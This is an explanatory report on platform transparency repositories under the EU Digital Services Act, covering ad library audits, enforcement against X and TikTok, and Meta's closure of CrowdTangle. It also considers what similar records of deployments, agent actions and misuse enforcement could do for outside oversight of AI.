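# Public transparency repositories and the outside oversight of deployed AI

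## What is a transparency repository, and what would one for AI record?

A transparency repository is a standing, searchable record of what a company's systems do, or of the decisions the company takes, that outsiders can consult. The best-known examples are advertising libraries. Facebook opened its library in May 2018, and Google and Twitter soon followed. Each library let anyone search the political advertisements on the company's service and see details such as the buyer's name, the money spent and the number of views. *Platform ad archives* (Leerssen, Ausloos and colleagues, 2019) argues that the companies, though formally acting voluntarily, had no commercial reason to open up their advertising business and were trying to stave off binding law.

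The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs online platforms and search engines, requires the largest services to keep a public repository of the advertisements they show. It also requires platforms to file a statement of reasons, a structured notice, when they remove or restrict a user's content. These notices go into the DSA Transparency Database, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, launched in September 2023. Platforms submit the notices and the Commission runs the database, so record keeping can involve more than one party.

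Unlike a repository, a transparency report gives totals for a period, and the largest services must publish one at least every six months. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) contrasts the database, which holds individual moderation decisions day by day, with the reports, which hold aggregated figures. Totals are useful for seeing how large a problem is and whether it is growing, as the Social Science Research Council points out, but nobody can use them to check whether a particular decision was right. Silverman, in *What is meaningful transparency?*, grants that moderation reports have improved in response to outside criticism but still thinks they need more auditing.

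Regulators also hold their own files. Under Article 40(1) of the DSA, in the text from the Council of the European Union, the authorities can demand whatever data they need to check compliance, but may use it only for that purpose. A company may also cut confidential passages from the risk and audit reports it publishes if it sends the authorities the full version. These files may contain far more than any public repository, but outsiders cannot search them and mostly learn what they contain when a regulator acts.

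Article 37 also requires each of the largest services to commission an audit at least once a year, at its own expense. The auditor must have no conflict of interest, may not take a fee that depends on the result, and must give one of three opinions: positive, positive with comments, or negative. This is a real check, because the auditor gets access to data and premises that no journalist will get. But the auditor answers only the questions they thought to ask that year, while a repository lets other people later investigate questions that nobody had in mind when the record began. Leerssen and colleagues note that audits and academic partnerships serve chosen groups, whereas an open archive also serves journalists, activists, public authorities and an advertiser's rivals.

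### Levels of access

Information can be disclosed to everyone or only to certain groups. In *Transparency Requirements for Digital Social Media Platforms*, MacCarthy (2020) proposed three levels of access. The public would see a platform's content rules, political advertisements and moderation data. Vetted researchers would also get technical descriptions of the algorithms that rank and recommend content. Only regulators would get personal and commercially sensitive data.

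The DSA has the same three levels:

- Public: the ad repository, which anyone can search.
- Vetted: non-public data for researchers whom a national authority has approved, under Article 40(4). A team might ask, for instance, what a recommender system showed to teenagers who had searched for dieting advice.
- Regulator only: a platform's explanation, on demand, of how it designed and tested its algorithms.

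Article 40(12) also gives researchers a right to collect data that is already visible on a service's interface. They must meet fewer requirements for this public-data access than for vetted access.

The EU, unlike MacCarthy, allows vetted researchers to access sensitive data. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), a company's commercial interests don't automatically justify refusing a request, but they can justify changing how researchers access the data, for example by having them work in a secure environment that the data never leaves. This matters for AI because almost everything worth studying in a chatbot's records is personal to someone.

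### The Digital Services Act in outline

The strictest tier of the DSA covers "very large" platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The Commission must first designate the service, usually based on user numbers the company reports, and the duties begin four months after it notifies the company. If the service stays under the threshold for a full year, the Commission must end the designation, as it did for the adult site Stripchat in May 2025. The Commission reviewed the threshold in November 2025 and found it well suited to its purpose, according to *The European Commission has published its first report under Article 91* by Poland's communications regulator, UKE.

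The European Commission's list of these services includes WhatsApp, with 51.7 million reported users, and YouTube, with 416.6 million. The list reached 28 services on 31 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026). ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot on the list.

The Commission alone enforces the duties that apply only to very large services. It shares other enforcement with the Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority in the country where the company has its EU base, which for many of the biggest services is Ireland. The coordinator also decides on researchers' applications for vetted access. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, a case usually starts with requests for information, followed by a formal investigation, preliminary findings and a decision, unless the company settles first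 by offering binding commitments. A decision can carry a fine of up to 6% of the company's total worldwide annual turnover. The fine for giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a request is capped at 1%. By late July 2026 the Commission had fined X €120 million, Temu €200 million and AliExpress €550 million.

Much of the tier turns on the idea of systemic risk. Very large services must assess such risks at least once a year and take steps against them. Article 34 lists four groups:

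1. the spread of illegal content;
2. harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression and the rights of the child;
3. harm to civic discourse, elections and public security;
4. harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, or people's physical and mental well-being.

The list also limits what researchers can ask for, because their projects must help to detect or understand these risks, or test the measures against them. The list suits harms that spread through content, and an AI agent that deletes a small firm's files has no obvious place in it.

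What outsiders can see contributes to enforcement. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026) concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. It lists publicly available external evidence among the grounds for the finding, along with Meta's own replies and complaints received through three national coordinators.

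### Why deployed AI is hard to watch

Advertising libraries were created to let the public see personalised advertisements, which, unlike newspaper advertisements, reach only the people they target. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Standard for Universal Digital Ad Transparency* explains that online advertisements go to one user at a time, so the old methods of monitoring broadcasts miss them.

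The same problem is worse for chatbots. Advertisers write for strangers and can hardly object when more strangers read their advertisements, but a chatbot conversation is private and partly written by the user, so nobody can simply publish it. Volunteers can donate their conversations, as volunteers sent the news organisation ProPublica the advertisements they saw on Facebook, but people who use a chatbot to plan a fraud will not donate theirs.

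Users can also get different answers to the same question, depending on the earlier conversation, stored settings and chance, since these models usually pick their words partly at random. An outsider who finds one dangerous answer therefore cannot tell whether it turns up once in ten attempts or once in a million. The company can also replace the model, its hidden instructions or its safety filters without renaming the product. Results from a test in March may not apply to the system in April, and by then no outsider can rerun the test on the March system.

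AI agents, which take actions such as browsing, sending messages or running code, add a further difficulty because their actions affect other people's systems. A website's operator who sees a visitor fill in a form may not know that the visitor was a program, or whose program it was. The AI company may have the agent's instructions and the user's identity without knowing what submitting the form did on the website.

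Bans are even harder to see. Followers may notice when a social network removes a popular post, but an AI account has no followers. If an AI company closes an account because its owner was writing malware, only the company and the user know, and neither has much reason to talk about it.

### Three candidate records

Three kinds of record would each cover part of this.

A deployment record would list the AI systems that a company has in service, with the model, product, purpose and start date of each. Governments already publish similar records of their own systems. Researchers have examined the US version in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (2026), the Canadian one in *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) and German ones in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026). The German study's checklist of entries includes the responsible institution, risk assessments and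 a contact address. An auditor looking into a harmful answer would use such a record to find out which version of the model was serving the product that day, and with which safeguards.

The second candidate is an action log for agents, a time-stamped record of what an agent did, with which tools and on whose behalf. It could hardly be public in full, because the entries would expose users' mail, purchases and files. An auditor would probably start with the owner of an affected system. If a server received certain commands at 2:05, for example, the auditor would ask whose agent sent them and on what instruction.

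A record of misuse enforcement would list the warnings, blocks and bans that a company issues, with the rule broken in each case and how the company found out. It would most resemble the EU's database of moderation decisions. The auditor would want to know what share of the accounts that broke a given rule the company acted against. Even an accurate record would give only the number of accounts the company acted against. Calculating the share also requires the total number that broke the rule, including those whose conversations the company never flagged.

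### Four tests

Whether any such record, for platforms or for AI, is worth having depends on four things.

1. Is the record complete? What counts is coverage, the share of the things that should be in the record that are in it. The DSA asks only for "reasonable efforts" to keep ad repositories accurate and complete. The first advertising libraries had gaps, partly because the platforms struggled to define a political advertisement and to spot one at scale. AI companies would meet the same trouble with words like "deployment" and "misuse".

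2. Can outsiders verify it? They need an independent baseline, meaning data that they gathered without the record keeper's help. They also need to get the record out. NetLab UFRJ, a research laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, argues that researchers must be able to copy structured data onto their own machines, outside environments that others control, so that other institutions can check the work. That is a fair demand for advertisements. It collides with the secure environments that the DSA allows for sensitive data, and chat logs are about as sensitive as data gets.

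3. Can the right people use it? Vetted access under the DSA requires affiliation with a research organisation, which leaves out most journalists. Public-data access is wider and takes in non-profit bodies. There are wrong people too: a public file explaining how a company caught each malware author would be a good manual for the next one.

4. Will it last? When Canada passed a law in 2018 that required registers of political advertising, Google stopped selling political advertisements there. In Washington State both Google and Facebook did the same when faced with disclosure rules. After comparing platforms, NetLab UFRJ concluded that access to data depends on corporate choice more than on any technical or legal limit. Entries can also expire while the repository lives on. The DSA lets a service drop an advertisement one year after it last ran, and a court case about an AI agent's actions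 could easily take longer than that to begin.

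## What have ad libraries shown outsiders, and what have they left out?

Facebook and Google opened their political ad archives voluntarily in 2018, so each company decided what to include and how outsiders could search it. In 2019 both added APIs, interfaces that let a program query a database directly. According to Mozilla's *Full Disclosure* (2024), Facebook's API did not show whom advertisers were paying to reach. It also limited the rate of searches and offered no bulk download, so nobody could check how complete the archive was. Google's API was easier to use but also lacked targeting data.

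Article 39 of the DSA turned this practice into a duty. It has applied to the first group of very large services since August 2023, and it covers every ad, not only political ones. Under its text, as reproduced in Prighter's *Additional online advertising transparency*, each entry must give:

- the content of the ad, including the product or brand and the subject matter;
- the person or company on whose behalf the ad runs, and whoever paid for it if that is someone else;
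- the period in which the service showed it;
- whether it was aimed at particular groups, and the main parameters used to include or exclude people;
- the number of people it reached, with a breakdown by EU country for targeted groups.

The repository must also hold posts that users have declared to be paid promotion, such as an influencer's video for a skin cream. Anyone must be able to search it by several criteria at once, through a "searchable and reliable tool" and through an API. An ad must stay in the repository while it runs and for one year after the service last showed it.

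When a platform removes an ad as illegal or against its terms, the repository must replace the ad's content, advertiser and payer with the reasons for the removal. Anyone who wants to study a scam ad therefore has to copy it before the platform removes it.

Several companies challenged these duties in court. Amazon won a temporary exemption that lasted until March 2024. Prescott (2026), in *Advertising Transparency Under the EU Digital Services Act*, explains why the companies' arguments based on irreparable harm and on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights failed.

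### Auditing Facebook with its own library

Even before the DSA, outsiders could use Facebook's ad library to audit the company. Facebook required buyers of political ads to prove their identity and declare who was paying. *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022) measured how well the company detected political ads that buyers had not declared as political.

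The library kept political ads for seven years but showed all other ads only while they were running, so an undeclared political ad that Facebook missed would disappear when it stopped running. To capture such ads in time, the team copied the ads of every page in its sample about once a day. Between July 2020 and February 2021, a period that included elections in the United States and Brazil, it collected 4.2 million political ads and 29.6 million other ads from 215,030 pages.

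Facebook flagged about 72,700 undeclared ads as political within 14 days of their first appearance. The researchers labelled flagged US ads by hand and estimated that 55% were not political. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Samples of ads misclassified by Facebook* includes one from a Ford dealer in Las Vegas that offered new models at "competitive pricing". Assuming the US error rate held worldwide, Facebook was right about some 32,500 of the ads it flagged. It missed 116,963 ads from plainly political pages, 61% more than the total it flagged. On the same assumption, it caught only 22% of the ads it should have caught.

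The count of missed ads is fairly reliable because Facebook's rules required political pages to declare every ad they ran, so the team did not have to judge each ad's content. The count is probably too low, though, because the sample excluded pages that had never run a declared or detected political ad. The library also had no record of ads that Facebook stopped before they ran, so the audit could not credit the company for them.

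The rate of undetected ads was 0.85% in the United States and as high as 45% in other countries. WXPR (2021) reported that more than 70,000 US political ads ran despite Facebook's temporary ban on them around the 2020 election.

When Facebook missed an undeclared ad, the ad ran without a disclaimer and then, as Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings* points out, disappeared from the public archive. Even when Facebook caught such an ad late and archived it, nobody could find out who had paid for it. Article 39 fixes the first problem, ads missing from the archive, by covering all ads, whether or not they are labeled correctly.

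### Is the ad in there at all?

Mozilla and the research company CheckFirst tested the repositories of eleven companies between December 2023 and January 2024. They captured 100 ads at random on each platform and searched for them in the repository 24 hours later by keyword or advertiser.

| Service | Ads found the next day |
|---|---|
| YouTube, LinkedIn, Snapchat, X | 100% |
| AliExpress | 99% |
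| Pinterest | 87% |
| Instagram, TikTok | 83% |
| Bing | about 75% |
| Google Search | 67% |
| Facebook | 65% |

On Booking.com, the testers had trouble matching any ad to its entry. Some of the low scores may be unfair. Google Search builds many ads from interchangeable pieces of text, and some entries may take two or three days to appear, so Mozilla could not be sure that the third it failed to find was actually missing.

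The high scores deserve at least as much suspicion. X scored 100%, but the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), which found X's repository in breach of Article 39, relies on a French study that found many ads missing. A researcher at the Institut des Systèmes Complexes in Paris had 31,362 ads that X showed to 151 users in France between September 2023 and April 2024. The repository returned 58% of a random sample of 250. It returned 52% of a second sample of 11,045 ads from large advertisers, even after the researcher had excluded one advertiser whose ads were all missing.

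X objected that the sample was very small, covered only France, and dated from the DSA's first months. The European Commission replied that X had mentioned only the smaller of the two samples. The Commission had also run its own check. In May 2024 it searched the repository for ads that an account called HeroWarsWeb had run in Germany, and got more than 260. In June it repeated the search for the same period and got an empty file, although some of those ads were less than a year old.

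The gap between 100% and 58% is most likely because Mozilla looked for ads the day after they ran, while the French study covered more than seven months. (The Commission describes Mozilla's test as ten ads shown to one user, but Mozilla's description of its method says 100 for each platform.) The French study attributed most of the missing ads to suspended or deleted accounts, whose ads nobody could retrieve any more. Those are probably the accounts a fraud investigator would most want to look up.

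Later work found gaps at Meta as well. *A Year Under the DSA* (Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues, 2026) used data from Who Targets Me, a browser extension that records the ads volunteers see and the "Why am I seeing this ad?" notice attached to each. The full collection held 48,511 notices from users in Germany, including 38,011 from Facebook that went back as far as 2017. To compare the data with the repositories, the team used ads from September 2024 to March 2025 and kept only those it could match to an entry. Among ads with a valid identifier, it found entries for 399 of 438 from Instagram but only 181 of 351 from Facebook. All the ads were less than a year old, so the retention limit cannot explain the missing entries, and the team could not establish the cause.

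It matched 1,458 ads on X. On YouTube it matched only 189 of 3,500, mostly because Google provides no identifier linking an ad on the screen to its repository entry. We can infer little from that low number about how many ads Google's repository holds, and with so few matches, hardly anyone can check.

A good test result can also become outdated. Snapchat scored 100% in Mozilla's test. Two years later, the Austrian institute ÖIAT compared four repositories and could not find most of the ads it had seen in Snapchat's feed in the company's repository. *Snapchat's DSA Ad Transparency*, an April 2026 investigation by AI Forensics, found the repository unavailable 99.7% of the time. Snap's engineers addressed the rate limiting that caused this after AI Forensics told the company, which suggests that nobody at Snap had been checking whether outsiders could access the repository.

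### What the entries leave out

ÖIAT's *Stress Testing Advertising Repositories* (2026) graded Meta, TikTok, Google and Snapchat on 13 criteria drawn from Article 39. On each criterion, a platform got a "yes", "partially yes", "partially no" or "no", based on the websites as of April 2026. The institute also took ads from the platforms' feeds and searched for them in the repositories, but it gives no counts for that part. None of the four platforms fully complied. Meta came closest and Snapchat did worst.

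The most obvious defect is missing content. TikTok's repository kept the video of an ad but dropped the description, the hashtags and the outgoing link. The link is often the best evidence for anyone tracing a scam, since it leads to the page where victims hand over their money. X gave only the web address of a post, which the advertiser could later edit or delete, and its terms forbade researchers to collect posts automatically. Researchers could not find every ad for an illegal product, for example, because X's repository had no text or images to search.

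Outsiders also can't trace an ad to whoever is behind it when the library omits the payer or identifies it unreliably. The European Commission found that X's entries did not identify the payer. X answered that naming private individuals would violate their privacy. The Commission rejected this argument, reasoning that people who buy ads do so as traders and should know that the law requires disclosure of their names.

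All four platforms in ÖIAT's comparison have a field for the payer, but advertisers can type anything into it. Google and Meta offer to verify identities against official documents, but many advertisers run ads without being verified. If an operation invents a different payer name for each of its pages, the field gives researchers little help in linking them.

The repositories are weakest on targeting data. Benzaamia and colleagues checked whether the reasons a platform gave in its notice to a user for showing an ad also appeared in the ad's public entry. The table shows how often the entry omitted a kind of targeting that the notice had mentioned.

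| Targeting mentioned to the user | Meta | Google | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interests and behaviour | 100% | 42% | 68% |
| Being on a list the advertiser supplied | 100% | 0% | 93% |
| Resembling the advertiser's existing audience | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Earlier contact with the advertiser | 100% | no cases | 68% |
| Location | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A few of these cells are based on very few ads (Google's 0% for supplied lists is based on one), but the pattern is clear enough. Meta publishes only age, gender and location. Google publishes broad headings such as "Demographic info" without the values, so a reader learns that age or gender may have been used but not whether the ad went to teenagers or pensioners. X publishes detailed terms without saying what kind of targeting they represent. X told one user that an ad had reached them because of an interest in data centres, while the repository listed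 laptop and desktop computers.

Inquiries into discrimination depend on this information. If a job ad reached only men, investigators first need to know whether the employer asked for men or the platform's software picked them. The same team tested Google by buying a YouTube ad. The researchers set the location to France, since choosing a location is compulsory, selected no other targeting, and left Google's automatic optimisation on. The repository then listed location, demographic information and contextual signals as the advertiser's choices. Either Google's system had added the last two and the repository wrongly attributed them to the advertiser, or nobody had used them and the repository was wrong to list them. The researchers tried to repeat the experiment on X but could not get verified as advertisers in time.

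Comparing notices with repositories is a limited check because the platform writes both. When they disagree, at least one must be incomplete or wrong, but agreement would not prove that either was right. The notices also have gaps. Benzaamia and colleagues ran 60 searches on YouTube from four new profiles and found 11 ads that all four received. Only the notices for the profile with personalisation and search history switched on listed its search terms as a reason. The notices for the other three mentioned only the time of day and general location.

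How badly Meta does here also depends on how one reads the law. ÖIAT rated its targeting data as compliant because the repository shows age, gender and location. Benzaamia and colleagues judged the same repository non-compliant because advertisers can target by much more than that. Article 39 requires platforms to disclose the "main parameters" used for targeting. The Commission could settle what this means by issuing guidelines, which the article allows, but it had issued none when X answered the charges against it, and X made their absence part of its defence.

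Reach figures are also coarse. TikTok and Google give ranges such as 1,000 to 10,000 people, so a scam that reached 1,100 people looks the same as one that reached 9,900. Google shows figures for only one country at a time, so a figure for the whole EU takes 27 queries.

Paid posts by influencers are mostly absent because the repositories can only include what creators declare. A check by the Commission and national consumer authorities, cited by Mozilla, found that only 20% of influencers systematically disclosed their commercial content. X did publish a file of declared posts, but it repeated every entry at least 57 times and, at 13 gigabytes, was too big to open with ordinary software.

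### Records that nobody can search

Even complete entries in an ad library are of little use if people can't find them. Google's website allows searches only by advertiser or web address, and Snapchat's only by the advertiser's exact username. X required every search to specify an advertiser, a single country and a range of dates. These tools work for a journalist who already suspects a particular company, but not for one who wants to find out who is advertising fake investment schemes this week.

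Before the 2024 European elections, AI Forensics used ads on Facebook and Instagram to analyse disinformation campaigns that were probably Russian. The European Commission cites this work as an example of research that X's repository made impossible, because researchers would have needed to know the advertisers' names before they could begin.

X's repository was also very slow. The Commission's engineers found that after a user requested a report, the page sent X's server a request every two seconds to check whether the file was ready, and delivered it only after exactly 100 requests. Every report therefore took 200 seconds, even an empty one. When the engineers sent the 100 requests in quick succession, the same report arrived in about 15 seconds or less. X denied slowing the tool on purpose and blamed its technical architecture. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the test, since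 the faster reports contained no errors. A political researcher comparing a few hundred candidates in several countries would have spent days waiting.

The API might have offered a way around this, but it did not work. Users who followed X's instructions got an error message and a link to a paid subscription. The Commission tried a subscription at $100 a month and got the same error. CheckFirst had told X about the fault in November 2023, and the API was still failing in February 2025.

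X said its outside auditors had concluded that the repository complied with Article 39, though their 2024 report also called the search output "overly challenging for the average user". The auditors had access to the company's premises for their annual audit. But the French study, which one researcher based on ads collected from 151 users, found that the repository was missing roughly half of its ads.

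More worryingly, ÖIAT's report, citing a Reuters investigation, describes indications that fraudulent ads were deliberately removed from Meta's repository to make fraud look rarer than it was to outside auditors.

### What enforcement has changed so far

The European Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and against TikTok in February 2024. X received preliminary findings on its ad repository in July 2024, and TikTok received its own the following spring. In a release of 15 May 2025, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's ad repository in breach* (European Commission, 2025), the Commission objected that TikTok did not provide the necessary information about the content of ads, the users they targeted or who paid for them. Euronews (2025) reported that the public also could not search the repository comprehensively.

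TikTok settled. On 5 December 2025 the Commission accepted commitments that Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission accepted TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under Digital Services Act* sets out. TikTok will:

- show each ad in full, as users saw it, with the links;
- update the repository within 24 hours;
- publish the advertiser's targeting criteria, along with the gender, age group and country of the people reached;
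- add search functions and filters.

These promises bind TikTok for five years, according to MLex's *TikTok’s commitments under DSA published in EU’s Official Journal* (2026). As written, they address the defects fairly well. TikTok had two to twelve months to carry them out, depending on the item, and in April 2026 ÖIAT found none of them in place.

X did not settle, and the Commission fined it €120 million on the same day. Agence Europe reported that €35 million of this was for the ad repository and the rest concerned paid verification badges and researchers' access to data. The Commission did not publish the decision until May 2026, months after a committee of the US House of Representatives had released it, as MLex noted in *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026).

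In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix the problems (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X promises better search, faster responses, more information about each ad and an API. It has six months to make these changes and must then submit an outside audit of them. The board of national regulators had advised that the plan as a whole was insufficient, chiefly because of weaknesses in the proposed audit. The Commission accepted the plan anyway, after clarifying several points that X must take into account. Given what the previous auditors approved, the board's concern seems reasonable.

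The cases have at least clarified what the duty requires. But nearly three years passed between the first duties under Article 39 and the acceptance of X's plan, and a platform could lawfully have removed an ad from autumn 2023 from its repository before the Commission made any decision.

### Political ads after Meta and Google stopped selling them

Meta and Google started their ad archives with political advertising, but both stopped accepting political ads in the EU in the autumn of 2025. The archives still hold older political ads from the EU but no longer receive new declared ones.

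The law does little to protect that history. In early 2024 both companies' archives still went back six years, but Mozilla warned at the time that the law required them to keep ads for only one. For an EU political ad that last ran in October 2025, that requirement ended in October 2026. From then on, Article 39 no longer obliges either company to keep any of the ads it sold before leaving, so comparisons between European elections depend on the companies choosing to keep the ads or on copies that researchers made in time. None of the tests described above examined what has happened to the older entries.

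Political messages will not all have disappeared either. Tens of thousands of political ads got through Facebook's ban in the United States, and an undeclared one in the EU would now be stored with commercial ads while it runs and for one year afterward. A researcher could search for it by keyword in Meta's repository but would have to guess the advertiser in Google's.

### What makes ads comparatively easy to record

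An ad is a discrete item with a first and last day, and the platform must store a copy in order to show it. The European Commission argued that X already held all the content it was failing to publish. The platform also charges for ads, so it needs an accurate list of them for billing, regardless of any transparency rules. An AI agent's work doesn't come in such units. An afternoon's work could count as one task, forty messages or several hundred clicks, and if two companies counted differently, nobody could compare their records.

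Advertisers are also paying customers who want attention, which is why the Commission could dismiss X's privacy argument so easily. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash or a divorce doesn't want attention, even if they pay for the service.

Finally, the platform has already shown the content to members of the public. The French study could detect that X's repository was losing ads because 151 people had seen those ads on their own screens. Mozilla's and ÖIAT's testers also started from ads they had seen, then looked for the entries. Someone checking an AI company's list of banned accounts would have no such starting point.

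## What did the closure of CrowdTangle show about voluntary access?

Ad libraries cover only what advertisers pay to show. Outsiders relied on CrowdTangle, a search and monitoring tool that Facebook (now Meta) bought in 2016, to follow ordinary public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta offered the tool voluntarily and closed it on 14 August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election.

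### What people did with it

Brandon Silverman and Matt Garmur founded CrowdTangle in 2011, and its early clients were publishers who wanted to know which stories were spreading. Users could search public posts, see how many likes, comments and shares each one had drawn, and follow chosen accounts over time. Facebook made the tool free after buying it. In 2020 academics still got access mainly by invitation, according to *‘Corona? 5G? or both?’*, a study of pandemic conspiracy theories. *Meta Is Getting Rid of CrowdTangle* (2024), published by the Columbia Journalism Review and Proof News, therefore slightly overstates access when it describes the tool as open to anyone. CrowdTangle covered only public pages, public groups and verified profiles.

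Silverman (2022), in *Testimony of Brandon Silverman*, told a US Senate subcommittee that CrowdTangle's users included hundreds of local newsrooms, fact-checkers, human rights groups in countries such as Myanmar and Ethiopia, and, in 2020, every local election board in the United States.

*Measuring the effect of Facebook's downranking interventions against groups and websites* describes how researchers used CrowdTangle to check whether Facebook enforced its own rules. Facebook had announced that it would show a group's posts to fewer people if the group repeatedly shared misinformation, but it did not publish the start date. To work out the date, the researchers searched CrowdTangle for the wording of the notice that Facebook sent to offenders, and found 100 posts in which group administrators had shared it. All but three dated from after 23 February 2021.

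The researchers then took a fact-checker's list of false articles and found 138 public groups that had repeatedly shared them. A Facebook employee had told a journalist that two strikes in 90 days could trigger the penalty, so the team used that rule to work out when each group should have been penalized. Likes, comments and shares per post were lower by a median of 31% during those periods than at other times. The policy therefore seemed real. It also seemed weak, because the groups' total engagement did not fall over the year and an administrator could cancel a strike by deleting the post. CrowdTangle gave no view counts, so the team had to infer lower visibility from lower engagement. Emmanuel Vincent, who led this line of research, told Poynter (2022) that Meta's representatives did not deny the findings.

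The other inquiry concerned Russian propaganda. In October 2017 Facebook acknowledged that about 10 million people had seen political ads bought by Russian agents. Jonathan Albright of Columbia University looked instead at ordinary posts, which an ad library would have missed. They came from six pages that the Russians had run while posing as American activists. Facebook had already deleted the pages, but CrowdTangle still held copies. In the last 500 posts of each page, Albright counted 19 million likes and comments and 340 million shares, according to Columbia Magazine's *Socializing with the Kremlin*.

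The share count looks oddly high compared with the likes, and David Karpf of George Washington University argued that most of the "people" who liked the pages were very likely Russian bots. According to an article carried by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, scholars would normally settle such a dispute with the data. They could not, because Facebook had changed CrowdTangle to hide posts from deleted pages. Engadget's *Facebook locks down key data as researchers analyze Russian influence* (2017) reported that Facebook told the Washington Post that the earlier access was a bug and that it had promised users to make deleted content inaccessible.

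### From purchase to closure

In 2018 the CrowdTangle team took on the mission of making Facebook the most transparent social media company. Two years later Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter, set up an automated Twitter account, @FacebooksTop10. Each day it listed the link posts by US pages that had drawn the most engagement, and right-wing commentators such as Ben Shapiro and Dan Bongino regularly dominated the list.

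Facebook objected that the list measured engagement, which is different from reach, since a post can provoke many reactions from a fairly small audience. The criticism was fair, but only Facebook's staff could see reach data, and the employees who wanted to publish it lost the argument inside the company, according to Axios' *Facebook's "see no evil" strategy*.

In April 2021 Facebook broke up the CrowdTangle team. Executives had fought for a year over data transparency, according to The New York Times' *Inside Facebook’s Data Wars*. Facebook said it wanted to integrate the tool better with the product team working on transparency. Silverman left later that year. In January 2022 the company reportedly stopped accepting new users, citing a shortage of staff. In February it reportedly began a formal process to shut the tool down, then held off while the EU negotiated the DSA. By that summer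 users were complaining that the tool hadn't been updated for 16 months, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Facebook’s gutting of CrowdTangle*.

In November 2023 Meta launched a replacement for CrowdTangle, the Meta Content Library. On 14 March 2024 it told CrowdTangle's users that the tool would close in five months. In an open letter signed by more than 170 people and organisations, the Mozilla Foundation asked Meta to keep it running until January 2025. Dozens of groups, including Human Rights Watch, sent a similar letter in May (Ortutay, 2024, *Meta axes misinformation monitor CrowdTangle despite watchdog warnings ahead of U.S. election*). The European Commission, which opened proceedings against Meta in April, said there was no adequate replacement with European elections approaching. Meta added election dashboards to CrowdTangle for each EU country but did not postpone the closure.

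Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, called CrowdTangle a "degrading tool" that showed only a sliver of what happened on Facebook. He was right on both points, but the tool was degrading because Meta had withdrawn staff from it, and its view was limited partly because Meta withheld data on how many people saw posts. Clegg also said CrowdTangle had been built for a different purpose. Alice Marwick, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, replied in Engadget's *Meta killed CrowdTangle, an ‘invaluable’ research tool* that Facebook employees had trained academics to use it.

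Meta's closure notice, *CrowdTangle*, also cites the law, saying that the new library is designed to help the company meet "new regulatory requirements" on data sharing. That is a reason to build the library but not to close the older tool, and the regulator responsible for the EU requirements objected to the closure. If AlgorithmWatch's account is right, the prospect of the DSA kept CrowdTangle open for longer. The law may still have helped Meta narrow access to its data, since the law's access rules gave the company an opening to exclude journalists, as AlgorithmWatch warned in 2022.

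### How the replacement compares

Before the closure, CJR published an investigation that Proof News had carried out with the Algorithmic Transparency Institute and the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. It found that the library had fewer features than CrowdTangle on eleven key topics. Meta has since filled some of the gaps. The last column of the table follows Meta's April 2026 description of the library.

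| | CrowdTangle | Content Library, mid-2024 | Content Library, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main users | Newsrooms, researchers, fact-checkers, election officials | Academic and non-profit researchers | Academic and non-profit researchers |
| Personal profiles covered | Verified only | Verified, or 25,000 followers | Verified, or 100 followers |
| View counts | No | Yes | Yes |
| Text of comments | No | Yes | Yes |
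| Export of posts | Yes, including automatic feeds | Restricted | Large or verified accounts only |
| Following chosen accounts over time | Yes | No | Dashboards with post feeds and trend charts |

The library clearly covers more than CrowdTangle did. According to Meta's changelog, the follower threshold for personal accounts dropped to 1,000 in November 2024 and to 100 a year later. The library also includes Threads posts, WhatsApp channels and Facebook Marketplace listings. A team repeating the study of Facebook's misinformation penalty could now use view counts, which the penalty is supposed to reduce. Broader coverage doesn't guarantee that the library returns everything it should.

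Researchers cannot look up a post by its web address or Facebook identifier, according to *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026). If they see a suspicious post on a phone, they have to search for its text and try to recognise it in the results.

The biggest loss is in who may use the library. Applicants must be affiliated with an academic institution, or with a non-profit organisation whose main purpose or core activity is research. This excludes commercial newsrooms. Meta said in 2024 that journalists at non-profit organisations could apply, according to Axios' *Meta shuts down data tool widely used by journalists* (2024), but the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom, still did not know in August whether it qualified. The Bureau's *Meta has pulled the plug on CrowdTangle* (2024) also objects to the rule that users may publish tables and graphs but no personal data,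 because a reporter who used the library to find someone inciting violence could not name them.

Eligible researchers also have to wait. The Secure Data Access Center, a French body, takes two to three weeks to review an application, and Meta typically needs another two to three weeks to process it. This delay is workable for a dissertation but too long for investigating a rumour about polling stations on the eve of an election.

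For large-scale analysis, researchers need the library's API, and they must work in a "clean room", a secure online environment that lets them export charts and code but not raw posts. They can choose between one run by the University of Michigan and one run by Meta. Since January 2026, Michigan's has charged each team $371 a month, plus $1,000 to start, according to SOMAR's *FAQ*, so a new team pays $5,452 in its first year. Meta's is free, which gives researchers a financial reason to study Meta on the company's own machines.

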